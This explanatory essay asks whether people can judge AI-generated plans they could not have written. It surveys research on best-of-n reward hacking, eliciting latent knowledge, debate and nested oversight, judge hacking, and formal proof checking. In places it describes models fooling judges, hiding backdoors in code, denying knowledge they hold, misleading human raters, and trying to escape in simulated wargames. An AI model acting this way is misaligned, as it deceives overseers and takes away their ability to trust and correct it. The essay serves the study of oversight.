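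Later experiments show the same fall. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), when a checker that ran each answer made the selection, the true score kept rising with the number of candidates, up to 0.83. When a learned judge made the selection, the true score peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while the judge's own scores kept rising. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that, under fairly general conditions, true value has at most one turning point as the number of candidates grows. Developers who can measure true value on a sample could therefore look for the peak and stop there, but nobody can do this for ten-year energy plans, because their true value becomes known too late.

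An experiment with simulated robot arms comes closer to Drexler's proposal to test plans in simulation. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot generate up to 75 candidate movements, predict the result of each and carry out the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. They deliberately put errors into the predictions. Over 60 tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 cut the share of attempts that broke a safety rule from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent. With perfect predictions, it fell to 4.5 per cent. Selection with flawed predictions still helped a little on average, but in one group of difficult tasks near human hands, going from 30 candidates to 75 raised the violation rate from 10 to 18 per cent.

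They also tried a stricter rule that discarded every movement predicted to be unsafe. Under one kind of error, the robot chose an unsafe movement that it had predicted to be safe in 95 decisions when it had five candidates, and in 161 when it had 75. A stricter veto can't remove these cases if it relies on the same predictions. The minister would need a second source of evidence about the grid, such as a trial in one region or a simulation that someone else built.

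The minister's choice among five plans applies too little selection to cause much of this trouble. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* notes that the divergence produced by best-of-*n* selection grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 candidates, and picking one plan out of five applies less than 1. The trouble is more likely to start earlier, when the service filters the plans. If it draws a million plans and uses a model of what ministers approve to choose the finalists, it applies up to 12.8 nats of selection based on that model's judgments, including its mistakes. Flaws that both the model and the minister tend to miss will then be over-represented in the five plans she sees.

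Developers can make selection less aggressive. Khattar and colleagues had the robot pick at random among movements, favouring those with high scores, and for one type of prediction error this cut violations from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent. It helped less with another type, and no single setting was best for every type. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, designed a version of best-of-*n* that penalises answers the system would rarely produce. Its performance provably doesn't decline as *n* grows, if the judge is usually right about which of two typical answers is better. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly lowers the scores of answers unlike those the judge normally evaluates, and quality kept improving with more candidates.

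For the minister, both methods would favour plans of a familiar kind, where the judge's scores are most reliable. The fifth plan would lose points because its control software is new, whether or not the software is dangerous. Good plans that no engineer would have thought of would also lose points, although finding such plans is a reason to ask an AI.

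## Can people judge plans they could not have written?

The minister's review protects her country only if she and her staff rarely approve harmful plans. None of them could have written the plans they review. Paul Christiano thinks people are generally good at this kind of judgment. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, thinks they are much worse at it than they realise.

### Is checking easier than producing?

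In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote that Yudkowsky was probably wrong, and clearly overconfident, to claim that people couldn't verify a powerful AI's plans. He thought the claim fitted badly with experience in research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

The best example offered on Christiano's side was computer hardware. Very few firms can build a good graphics chip or a quantum computer, but anyone who has one can run programs on it and see how well it performs. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a similar example. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but a visitor can quickly tell whether the site is working.

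So buyers can judge a product while knowing far less than its makers, provided they can use it. The minister can't use the grid because it exists only as a design. The person who offered the hardware example thought designs were also easier to check than to produce, but had less experience judging designs than products.

Wentworth's neatest counterexample is the halting problem in computer science. A program *halts* if it eventually stops running. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a single word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. Checking is harder than writing here because the checker must handle any program, while the writer can choose an easy one.

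A checker can refuse hard cases. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and gets one that is barely taller, can ask for a bigger pile. The minister can likewise send back any plan she can't follow. This protects her from plans that look obscure, but not from plans that look clear and have hidden flaws. Wentworth argued that an adversary would search for such plans.

Flaws can stay hidden even when nobody is trying to hide them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake. Defenders of Christiano's view can answer that once somebody points out a flaw, others can usually confirm it quickly. This is a good reason to use critics, but they help only if they find the flaw in time.

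Wentworth (2024), in *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, sees the same problem in the things he owns. He thinks that if he researched almost any of them, he would find it worse than it should be in some way he hadn't noticed when he bought it. For example, a desk and screen may hold his neck at a bad angle. He adjusts without thinking, his neck hurts hours later, and he has trouble working out why. Buyers don't notice such faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

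Several readers objected that noticing a bad chair is still easier than building a good one. They were right, but Wentworth was asking whether people check well enough, not whether checking is easier than producing. He argued that delegation is unsafe if people's survival depends on even one property they can't verify.

Christiano's claim could be true and still not help the minister. Suppose checking a plan always takes a hundredth of the work of writing it. If her staff could have written the plan with one person-year of work, they can check it in under four days. If writing it would have taken them 10,000 person-years, checking it takes 100 person-years, so a staff of a hundred would need a year, and she has only a month.

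### A proof that nobody had to read

People can now safely accept some mathematical work that is far beyond their own abilities. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. Reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, every day, would take about sixteen years.

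*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Each step is so small that a fairly simple program can confirm it, so checking the proof doesn't require understanding why it works. The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof was correct.

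People did have to check the statement, the formal sentence that the proof establishes. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described more than a year before the proof existed. In ordinary language, the hypothesis is that wherever a function called zeta equals zero, the input either is a negative even number or has real part one half. Experts in Lean and in number theory had examined the formal statement carefully.

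Computers did the rest of the checking. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 of the proof's files compiled without errors and that one independently written checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the final checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

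Because of that last precaution, nobody had to trust the AI much. Even if it knew far more mathematics than the reviewers or had goals of its own, an invalid step would still have failed the check.

The checkers themselves can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen an agent try this unless someone told it to. In response, he wrote a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. The community used it on the Riemann proof along with several others.

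### Three manuscripts and a sign error

In October 2026 OpenAI had released mathematics with much less checking. It published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, notes that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but these three did not.

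Somebody caught this mistake within a day, so ordinary reading sometimes catches errors. But we can't estimate how many errors remain from three withdrawals, because OpenAI could only withdraw manuscripts in which someone had found a mistake.

Lean code alone isn't enough either. Xena counts about 38 OpenAI results, out of 290 with Lean code, where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have thought that the paper's main theorem had been checked.

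A formal statement can also differ slightly from the intended one. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so this mistake would come to light. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be worse, because an AI could prove the easy version and every checker would accept the proof.

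The Riemann hypothesis avoided this trouble because its statement was short and mathematicians had agreed on it beforehand. But a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions in November 2026. If people can't check the definitions, a valid proof may prove something other than the intended theorem.

The minister's task is much harder, because no short, agreed statement describes a good electricity supply. A commenter on Wentworth's essay made a similar point about buying a fridge. Even if an AI proved mathematically that one fridge was best by the buyer's own long-term values, the buyer wouldn't know whether the proof's assumptions about those values were correct.

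### Software that comes with a proof

Drexler hopes that AI will make it practical to deliver ordinary software with a proof that it meets its specification. The buyer could then check the proof without trusting the system that wrote the program. The fifth electricity plan depends on new control software, so the government might require a proof that the software never sends current through a line while a crew is repairing it.

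The specification would have to come from people who know what they want. One sceptic gives the example of a contractor who delivers a large piece of code for an app. Formally specifying what the code should do can take as much work as writing it, and a security expert would still distrust the assumptions behind any proof that it is safe. The repair-crew proof, for instance, assumes that the list of lines under repair is accurate. If a crew forgets to report where it is working, the software can meet its specification and still kill someone.

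Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes another objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He considers formal verification an important part of making AI safe, but doubts that explicitly written software will outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Forecasting tomorrow's demand for electricity is probably one of them. Engineers could still protect the repair crews by putting a small, proven program between the forecasting system and the switches to block forbidden commands, but this wouldn't make the forecasts right.

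### Which parts of the electricity plan can people test?

Some plans have a complete formal test. Others have no such test, but people can try them easily and undo them if they fail. Plans whose effects come late or can't be undone are the hardest to judge. A large plan usually has parts of all three kinds.

A computer can fully test much of the network design. Grid planners commonly require that the power stay on if any single line or power station fails. With 2,000 lines, that means simulating 2,000 line failures. The minister could also require the grid to survive the loss of any two lines at once, which would take 1,999,000 simulations. Her engineers can run these tests without understanding how the planning service arrived at the layout. But the tests cover only the grid model and the range of demand that the engineers put into them.

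The government can try out a new tariff in one town, or run the control software in one region while staff in the old control room stay ready to take over. These trials would reveal common faults, including some that nobody could have predicted from the plan, but they would reveal much less about rare ones. If serious blackouts happen at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of seeing none in three years is e^(−3*λ*), which is about 5 per cent when *λ* is 1. Three years without a blackout therefore only rule out a rate above about one a year, with 95 per cent confidence. Three years without a blackout in any of ten regions could lower that limit to one per region every ten years, if the regions failed independently. Even then, the trials might miss a fault that appears only when the software runs the whole country.

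The nuclear plan has the clearest example of a late effect. If every reactor has the same design, a fault that takes twenty years to appear could affect the whole fleet at once. Building one reactor first would reveal problems with cost and construction, but it would take twenty years to reveal that fault. Some harm is also permanent even if the government learns from it, such as the loss of species when a river runs dry. One of Wentworth's readers gives hydrogenated vegetable oil as an example of ideas that seemed good until people had made and sold the product, with the faults sometimes taking decades to become clear.

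Christiano is less optimistic about this last group than his general claim suggests. In the same essay, he warns that many bad actions have no recognisable consequences for years, and that by then the world may be too complex for people to judge whether the consequences are good. Much of his research is about what to do in such cases.

### A plan that fools the camera

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, published a report on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows about things that people can't observe. The report's main example is an AI that operates a vault holding a diamond. The vault's machinery is so complicated that the owner can read a plan for running it and have no idea what the plan will do, like a medieval metalworker looking at drawings of an air conditioner.

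The owner has a camera pointed at the diamond and a model that predicts what the camera will show after any plan. She approves a plan if the predicted picture shows the diamond in its place. Suppose that in one plan a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predicted picture still appears to show the diamond in its place, so she approves the plan. Her false approval rate for plans like this is 100 per cent, and studying the picture more carefully won't lower it.

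The minister relies on something like this camera when she judges plans by their predicted statistics. Suppose she requires the river to stay below 28 degrees at the official gauge. A search through thousands of layouts may favour one that releases hot cooling water just downstream of the gauge, because it is cheaper and still meets the requirement. The predicted reading is acceptable, but fish die two kilometres further downstream, and the minister is misled even though nobody meant to deceive her. She could ask for a second gauge if she thought of it, but Christiano warns that an AI might exploit facts so unfamiliar that people wouldn't recognise the tampering even after studying its proposed actions for a very long time.

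The vault example offers some hope, because the model may have had to predict that the thief would take the diamond in order to predict the picture. If so, the information the owner needs is already somewhere inside the model, and she could try training it to answer "Is the diamond still there?" by rewarding correct answers in all the cases she can check.

However, two different ways of answering would earn the same reward. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes them in ARC's terms. A *direct translator* reports what the model itself has worked out, while a *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence available. Both give the right answer in ordinary cases. When the thief leaves a photograph, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes, but the owner can't train on that case because she doesn't know the answer. Christiano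 also thinks a model may well learn to simulate people, because a system that understands the world already has a model of human judgment it can quickly reuse.

By 2026 researchers had made this problem more precise but had not solved it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that uses reports of temperature, rainfall and wind to answer questions about the weather. Its developers also want to ask about sunshine, but they have no measurements of it and so can't directly reward correct answers. The researchers proved that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the system's behavior can guarantee an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. A system that gives whatever answer its evaluators would mark as true can do just as well in training as an honest one.

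The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely. It also doesn't exclude methods that use a model's internal activity. Earlier studies, which *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* summarises, found that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can recover some information about what is true from that activity. The paper's own approach is to train a model under evaluators of varying quality and tell it how good each one is. The hope is that people can later ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging, even though no such evaluator took part in training.

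In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model, for example, gave replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then tested techniques for helping a language-model auditor guess the secret. The most effective techniques involved writing the beginning of a reply and letting the model continue it, which often revealed what the model denied when asked directly.

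This is encouraging for cases where a model already has a simple fact in a form people can understand. A forecast of how the minister's grid will behave in year eight may not be so simple. The researchers also knew when an auditor had guessed the secret correctly, because they had chosen it, but the minister would have to decide whether to believe the answer before anyone could check it.

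## What happens when weaker judges choose among stronger advisers' proposals?

Researchers study this question in small experiments because nobody can yet watch ministers choose among plans from a far more capable AI and wait ten years to see how each choice turns out. They give a weaker judge a task to which they already know the answer, along with advice from someone more capable, and count how often the judge gets it right.

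### A chess player with two lying advisers

In late 2023, members of the online forum LessWrong played two games of what they called Deception Chess. A weak player faced a computer and discussed the moves with three stronger players on a chat server. One adviser wanted the player to win and the other two wanted the player to lose, but the player didn't know who was who.

*Deception Chess*, the organiser's account of the first game, puts the player's rating at roughly 800 to 900, the advisers' at 1500 to 1600 and the computer's at 1200 to 1300. Ratings like these predict results. A player rated *g* points below an opponent has an expected score of

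1 / (1 + 10^(*g*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Taking the middle of each range, the player, Alex, would have scored about 9 per cent against the computer on his own, and an adviser would have scored about 85 per cent. Alex won.

Alex won without working out whom to trust. At the end he thought it 70 per cent likely that one of the liars was the honest adviser. He had concentrated on judging the moves rather than testing the advisers, and he found judging moves much easier than thinking of them, as Christiano would expect. He also avoided anything that looked risky. Near the end, the honest adviser recommended a sacrifice, believing it led to a simple winning position, but Alex turned it down because it looked like a trap.

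The win is weak evidence. It was a single game, and the computer gave away a pawn and a half in the opening and played terribly after move 25. One of the lying advisers had planned to give good advice until Alex trusted him and then betray that trust, but the game ended first. His biggest effect on the game was to steer Alex away from a move by claiming it would get Alex's queen trapped. He had made up the danger, but later analysis showed that the queen really could have been trapped.

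In the second game the player was new to chess, the advisers were rated about 1900, and the player lost. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with him, so they argued from general principles, and the honest one found it hard to show why his suggestions were better than the liars'. The honest adviser called one capture a horrible blunder, but the player was running out of time, made the capture and lost his queen. After the game he correctly identified both liars. The gap in ability was wider than in the first game, but the player also struggled with chess notation and the clock, so it isn't clear how much the gap mattered.

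A dishonest adviser may need only a few bad suggestions to ruin a plan. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) measured how much a player gains by secretly consulting a chess engine. One well-chosen engine move per game raised White's average score from 0.51 to 0.67, and four raised it to 0.91. These results suggest that a few decisions settle most games, though the study measured help rather than sabotage. If sabotage works similarly, an adviser could be honest on nearly every page of the minister's plan and still ruin it, and the honest pages would make her more likely to believe the rest.

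### What a person adds to a good chess engine

Chess engines don't lie to their users, so games in which people choose among engine moves test only whether the person's choice improves on the engine's. For a while it did. In "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, teams of people and engines outperformed the best people and the best engines playing alone (Shoresh, 2024, *Modeling the Centaur*).

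Branwen's account of how people later became a liability in such games relies partly on hurried mistakes, like clicking on the wrong square. Correspondence chess is closer to the minister's situation, because players may use any engine and think about a move for days. ChessBase's *A 30 month tournament* describes Leonardo Ljubicic, an engineer who won the 28th world correspondence championship by analysing for two to three hours a day and twice as long at weekends. According to the article, the human factor improved the results and was, for once, not a source of error.

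In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, describes how quickly this changed. For a 2017 game, he prepared a new move that engines had overlooked. It appeared to let Black win a piece, both at first glance and to an engine searching only a few moves ahead, but a longer look showed that White was winning. Then engines based on neural networks arrived. In the world final, which ran from 2020 to 2022, Edwards spent 37 moves forcing one opponent to advance a single pawn. He believed he could force the next advance too, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which is grounds for a draw.

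Edwards took the title with two wins and 14 draws. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that one win came from an opponent's apparent clerical error and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The other 120 games of the final produced only one ordinary win. The next final, which finished in 2025, had ten joint champions.

All these draws don't prove that people make the engines' moves worse. Both players have excellent engines, and if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a person can add little. Edwards still chose what kind of game to play, and left most of the calculation to the engine. In American Chess Magazine (2023), he says the key with White is to choose openings that lead to fixed pawn structures and leave room for long manoeuvres, even when the engine rates the position as exactly equal. He also warns players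 against choosing inferior openings because they are fond of them. His approach is close to the division Drexler recommends between strategy and tactics.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, separates two claims that people often run together. Let P(H) be how well a person does alone, P(A) how well the AI does alone, and P(H + A) how well they do together. Then

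augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

The review cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Across many experiments, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but they did no better on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

A person who improves on a weaker AI's choices can make a stronger AI's choices worse. Suppose a person corrects half of an AI's wrong choices but also replaces a tenth of its right ones with wrong ones. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the two together are right 82 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5). If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, the two together are right only 88 per cent of the time. To break even with the better AI while still correcting half of its wrong choices, the person could spoil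 only about one right choice in 38.

However, a safeguard should be judged by the serious harm it prevents, not by average performance. A chess player who rejects the engine's move must immediately play another, usually worse one, whereas the minister can reject a plan and keep the current grid for another year. If she wrongly rejects several good plans but stops one that would have done permanent damage, her country is better off, even though most of her choices were worse than the planning service's. The chess results are therefore a stronger argument against letting people adjust a plan's details than against letting them veto it.

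### Two advisers and a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called *debate* in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers to a question over several rounds, responding to each other's arguments, and a weaker judge reads the transcript and picks the winner. Developers can use the verdict directly or as a reward in training. They hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so that a judge who could not have found a flaw alone will recognise it once the opponent points it out. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears a single adviser argue for one answer, which may be wrong.

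In results from 2024, how much debate helped depended on what the judge could see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. Debate helped weaker judges, and it helped more when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested mathematics, coding and logic tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks, and debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Some of the benefit in the hidden-text experiments probably came from debaters quoting useful passages. The minister can read the whole plan, so she needs help understanding it more than she needs quotations from it.

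*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge who can see everything. A stronger AI model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. In three of the five pairs of models tested, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference.

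Where debate worked, it cut the false approval rate, the share of wrong solutions that the judge endorsed, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The minister needs this kind of improvement. Almost all of it came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit.

Pairs succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Among the correct verdicts that researchers reviewed from one unsuccessful pair, the judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent when it heard only the proposer, but in 16 to 31 per cent when a critic was involved. With a critic, the judge began to summarise the two opinions instead of examining the solution. A busy ministry could easily make the same mistake when it receives a well-written critical report on a plan.

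In one of the successful pairs, the stronger model solved 62.5 per cent of the logic puzzles on its own and the judge only 12.5 per cent, so a wide gap in problem-solving ability did not prevent success. But these puzzles come with worked examples, so a judge can test a proposed rule against them even if it couldn't have found the rule itself. The researchers also warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general law.

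People may gain more from debate than AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, consulted AI, and chose again. In the main debate condition, where people read a short debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent. Among people who instead questioned a single adviser, it went from 51 to 49 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

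The improvement is real, but 42 per cent of the judges still chose the false statement after the debate, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. More confident judges were more often right. When this group was pooled with people who later discussed the debate in groups, accuracy was 61 per cent overall and 75 per cent among the most confident quarter or so. Combining judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65 per cent, but letting them discuss the debate afterwards did not improve it. The minister might do well to collect her advisers' verdicts separately before they meet.

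AI judges gave mixed results on the same material. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance, and a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 deliberated, a lone copy with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone copy with the wrong answer corrected itself. Panels of different models reversed this pattern, which lends some support to Drexler's preference for diverse critics.

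Other formats may suit weak judges better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step towards a shared answer instead of trying to win. With one pair of advisers, this beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average for the weakest judges but did slightly worse than debate for stronger ones. A weak judge may find it easier to follow an agreed chain of steps than to judge a debate. But a shared answer gives the judge no warning if both advisers have made the same mistake or both want to mislead.

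### Does the gap or the judge matter more?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight falls as the system being overseen becomes more capable. They had many language models play four games against each other. In each game, an overseer tried to catch or resist an adversary, and every model played both roles.

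The researchers gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an adversary, using the chess formula above. They then compared these with the model's general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, then levels off once extra ability no longer helps. On the rising part,

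game rating = *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁)

where *g* is general ability, *g*₁ is the level at which ability begins to matter, *E*₁ is the game rating at that level, and *α* is how much each extra point of general ability is worth in the game.

The slope *α* matters as much as the gap in general ability. Suppose an overseer and an adversary start out evenly matched, and the adversary then gains 400 points of general ability. The overseer's chance of winning falls from 50 to 9 per cent if the adversary's *α* is 1, but only to 36 per cent if it is 0.25.

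In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify one secret killer through discussion. In Debate, a judge tries to pick the right answer after two models argue. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a working program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, a model playing an AI inside a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while another model tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides what happens. The researchers' estimates are for a gap of 400 points in general ability.

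| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Helps both sides, villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Helps the judge, barely helps debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Helps both sides, attackers more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Helps the monitor, barely helps the escaping AI | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure, but it can't be compared directly with the others because a judge who tossed a coin would score 50 per cent in Debate, while a random overseer would almost never win the other games.

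These estimates already include help from intermediate systems. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still, and so on up to the system of concern. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If three steps each have an 80 per cent chance of success, all three succeed only 51 per cent of the time. The researchers calculated the best number of steps for each game, but the estimated chances of success still fall further as the gap grows beyond 400 points.

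The percentages are less reliable than they look. In the Backdoor Code games, even the strongest attackers did not significantly exceed a 50 per cent success rate against the weakest inspectors, so the estimate of 10 per cent for the inspectors must come from extending the fitted lines beyond the observed games. More capable attackers won more often because more of their faults worked, not because they hid them better. The models also acted maliciously because a prompt told them to, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to that of a system that actually intends to deceive.

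The slopes may be more informative than the percentages. In Debate and Wargames, a more capable adversary was barely harder to beat, while a more capable overseer won more often. If judging plans is like this, the minister should worry less about how far ahead the planning service is and more about how well her staff judge its plans. If it is like Backdoor Code, better staff would help less, and each improvement in the service would make her position worse. Looking for a hidden fault in the fifth plan's control software is uncomfortably like Backdoor Code.

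Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared the two explanations directly, using small language models trained to solve school mathematics problems for an AI judge's approval. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were ultimately fooled less deeply. In two comparisons planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over the model was fooled sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if the gap determined how quickly judges are fooled. But the experiment had only 12 pairings of model and judge, too few to formally separate the two explanations. All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the model they judged, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are far behind.

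### Advisers that learn what the judge will accept

Wang's experiment also shows that a judge's false approval rate can change while the judge stays the same. The strongest judge at first accepted 16 per cent of the smaller model's wrong answers. After the model had trained for 100 to 150 rounds to win its approval, the judge accepted 47 per cent. Other judges eventually accepted between 76 and 99 per cent of wrong answers. One small judge's approval of the smaller model's answers to new problems rose from 62 to 100 per cent, while the share of correct answers fell from 33 to 2 per cent.

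The errors the judge accepted could look harmless. In one solution it accepted, about three children who draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, every step is right until the model adds the numbers and gets 31 instead of 41.

No pairing raised accuracy on fresh problems by more than 4 percentage points on average. To check whether the judges were limiting the gains, Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. The larger model then improved by 5.4 points, but the smaller one showed no detectable gain, so the training recipe may have been part of the problem for that model.

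Something similar can happen with human judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on human approval can reward answers that are convincing but factually flawed. For the minister, this means a test of her staff's judgment goes out of date. If they wrongly approve 10 per cent of harmful plans this year, and the service then trains on their decisions, the figure to put into the screening formula next year could be much higher, even though the staff are just as careful as before.

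Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could slow reward hacking, in which a model learns to win approval without giving better answers. They trained a Google Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems for the approval of a weaker Gemini model. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the accuracy of the solver's answers peaked and then declined. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and the critic's reward rose when the solver's fell. The judge's reliability then held roughly steady for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

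Debate's peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent against 72.6. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between 72.6 and 77.3. Staying at the peak matters more in practice than raising it, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

But debate worked only after the researchers limited the critic's length. In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections, which impressed the judge, and it soon won on almost every problem whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated faults properly. The researchers think that without some such restriction, debate training will probably produce a critic that fools the judge by default. Even without an answer key, developers would notice a critic that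 won nearly every time, but it would be much harder to notice one that won slightly too often on the most important questions.

### Judging work that has no answer key

Nearly all these experiments use tasks with known answers so that researchers can count the judge's mistakes. This favours the judge, because a mathematics problem, a short program or a chess position contains most of what is needed to check it, while the effects of an energy plan depend on rivers, voters and equipment that the plan only describes. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the same criticism of tests of AI researchers, most of which cover narrow tasks with easily verified results.

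Suppose an AI system invents a new way to train models and exaggerates how well it works. Researchers can try the method and measure the gain themselves. But a minister who receives an exaggerated forecast for year eight of a plan can't compare it with the actual results until that year.

The experiments were also short. Alex and his advisers finished in two and a half hours, and Carro's judges read a few hundred words. More time would probably help a judge, but it would also help a dishonest adviser who needs time to earn trust, as one of Alex's liars did. The stakes were small too. People might take more care over a national grid than over an online study, but they might equally come under pressure to approve something.

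None of the experiments was large enough to establish the very low error rates that dangerous plans would require. As with the regional trials that saw no blackouts, a clean record can only show that the error rate is below some limit. If judges review *n* harmful plans and approve none, the upper limit on their false approval rate is about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. If all 507 people in the study by Carro and colleagues had each judged a harmful plan and rejected it, the rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, or about one in 170. To show that it was below one in 11,000, the standard in the earlier example where 99 per cent of plans were harmful, judges would have to reject about 33,000 harmful plans without approving any. AI judges could easily make that many decisions, and Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 from them, but those judges often responded to debate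 differently from people.

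## Can AI critics see what the human judge cannot?

An AI critic can be as capable as the system that wrote the plan, so it might find faults that the minister and her staff would miss. Drexler wants people to choose with the help of AI systems that compete to identify problems. But the minister can't easily judge the critic either, and it might cooperate with the system that wrote the plan against her.

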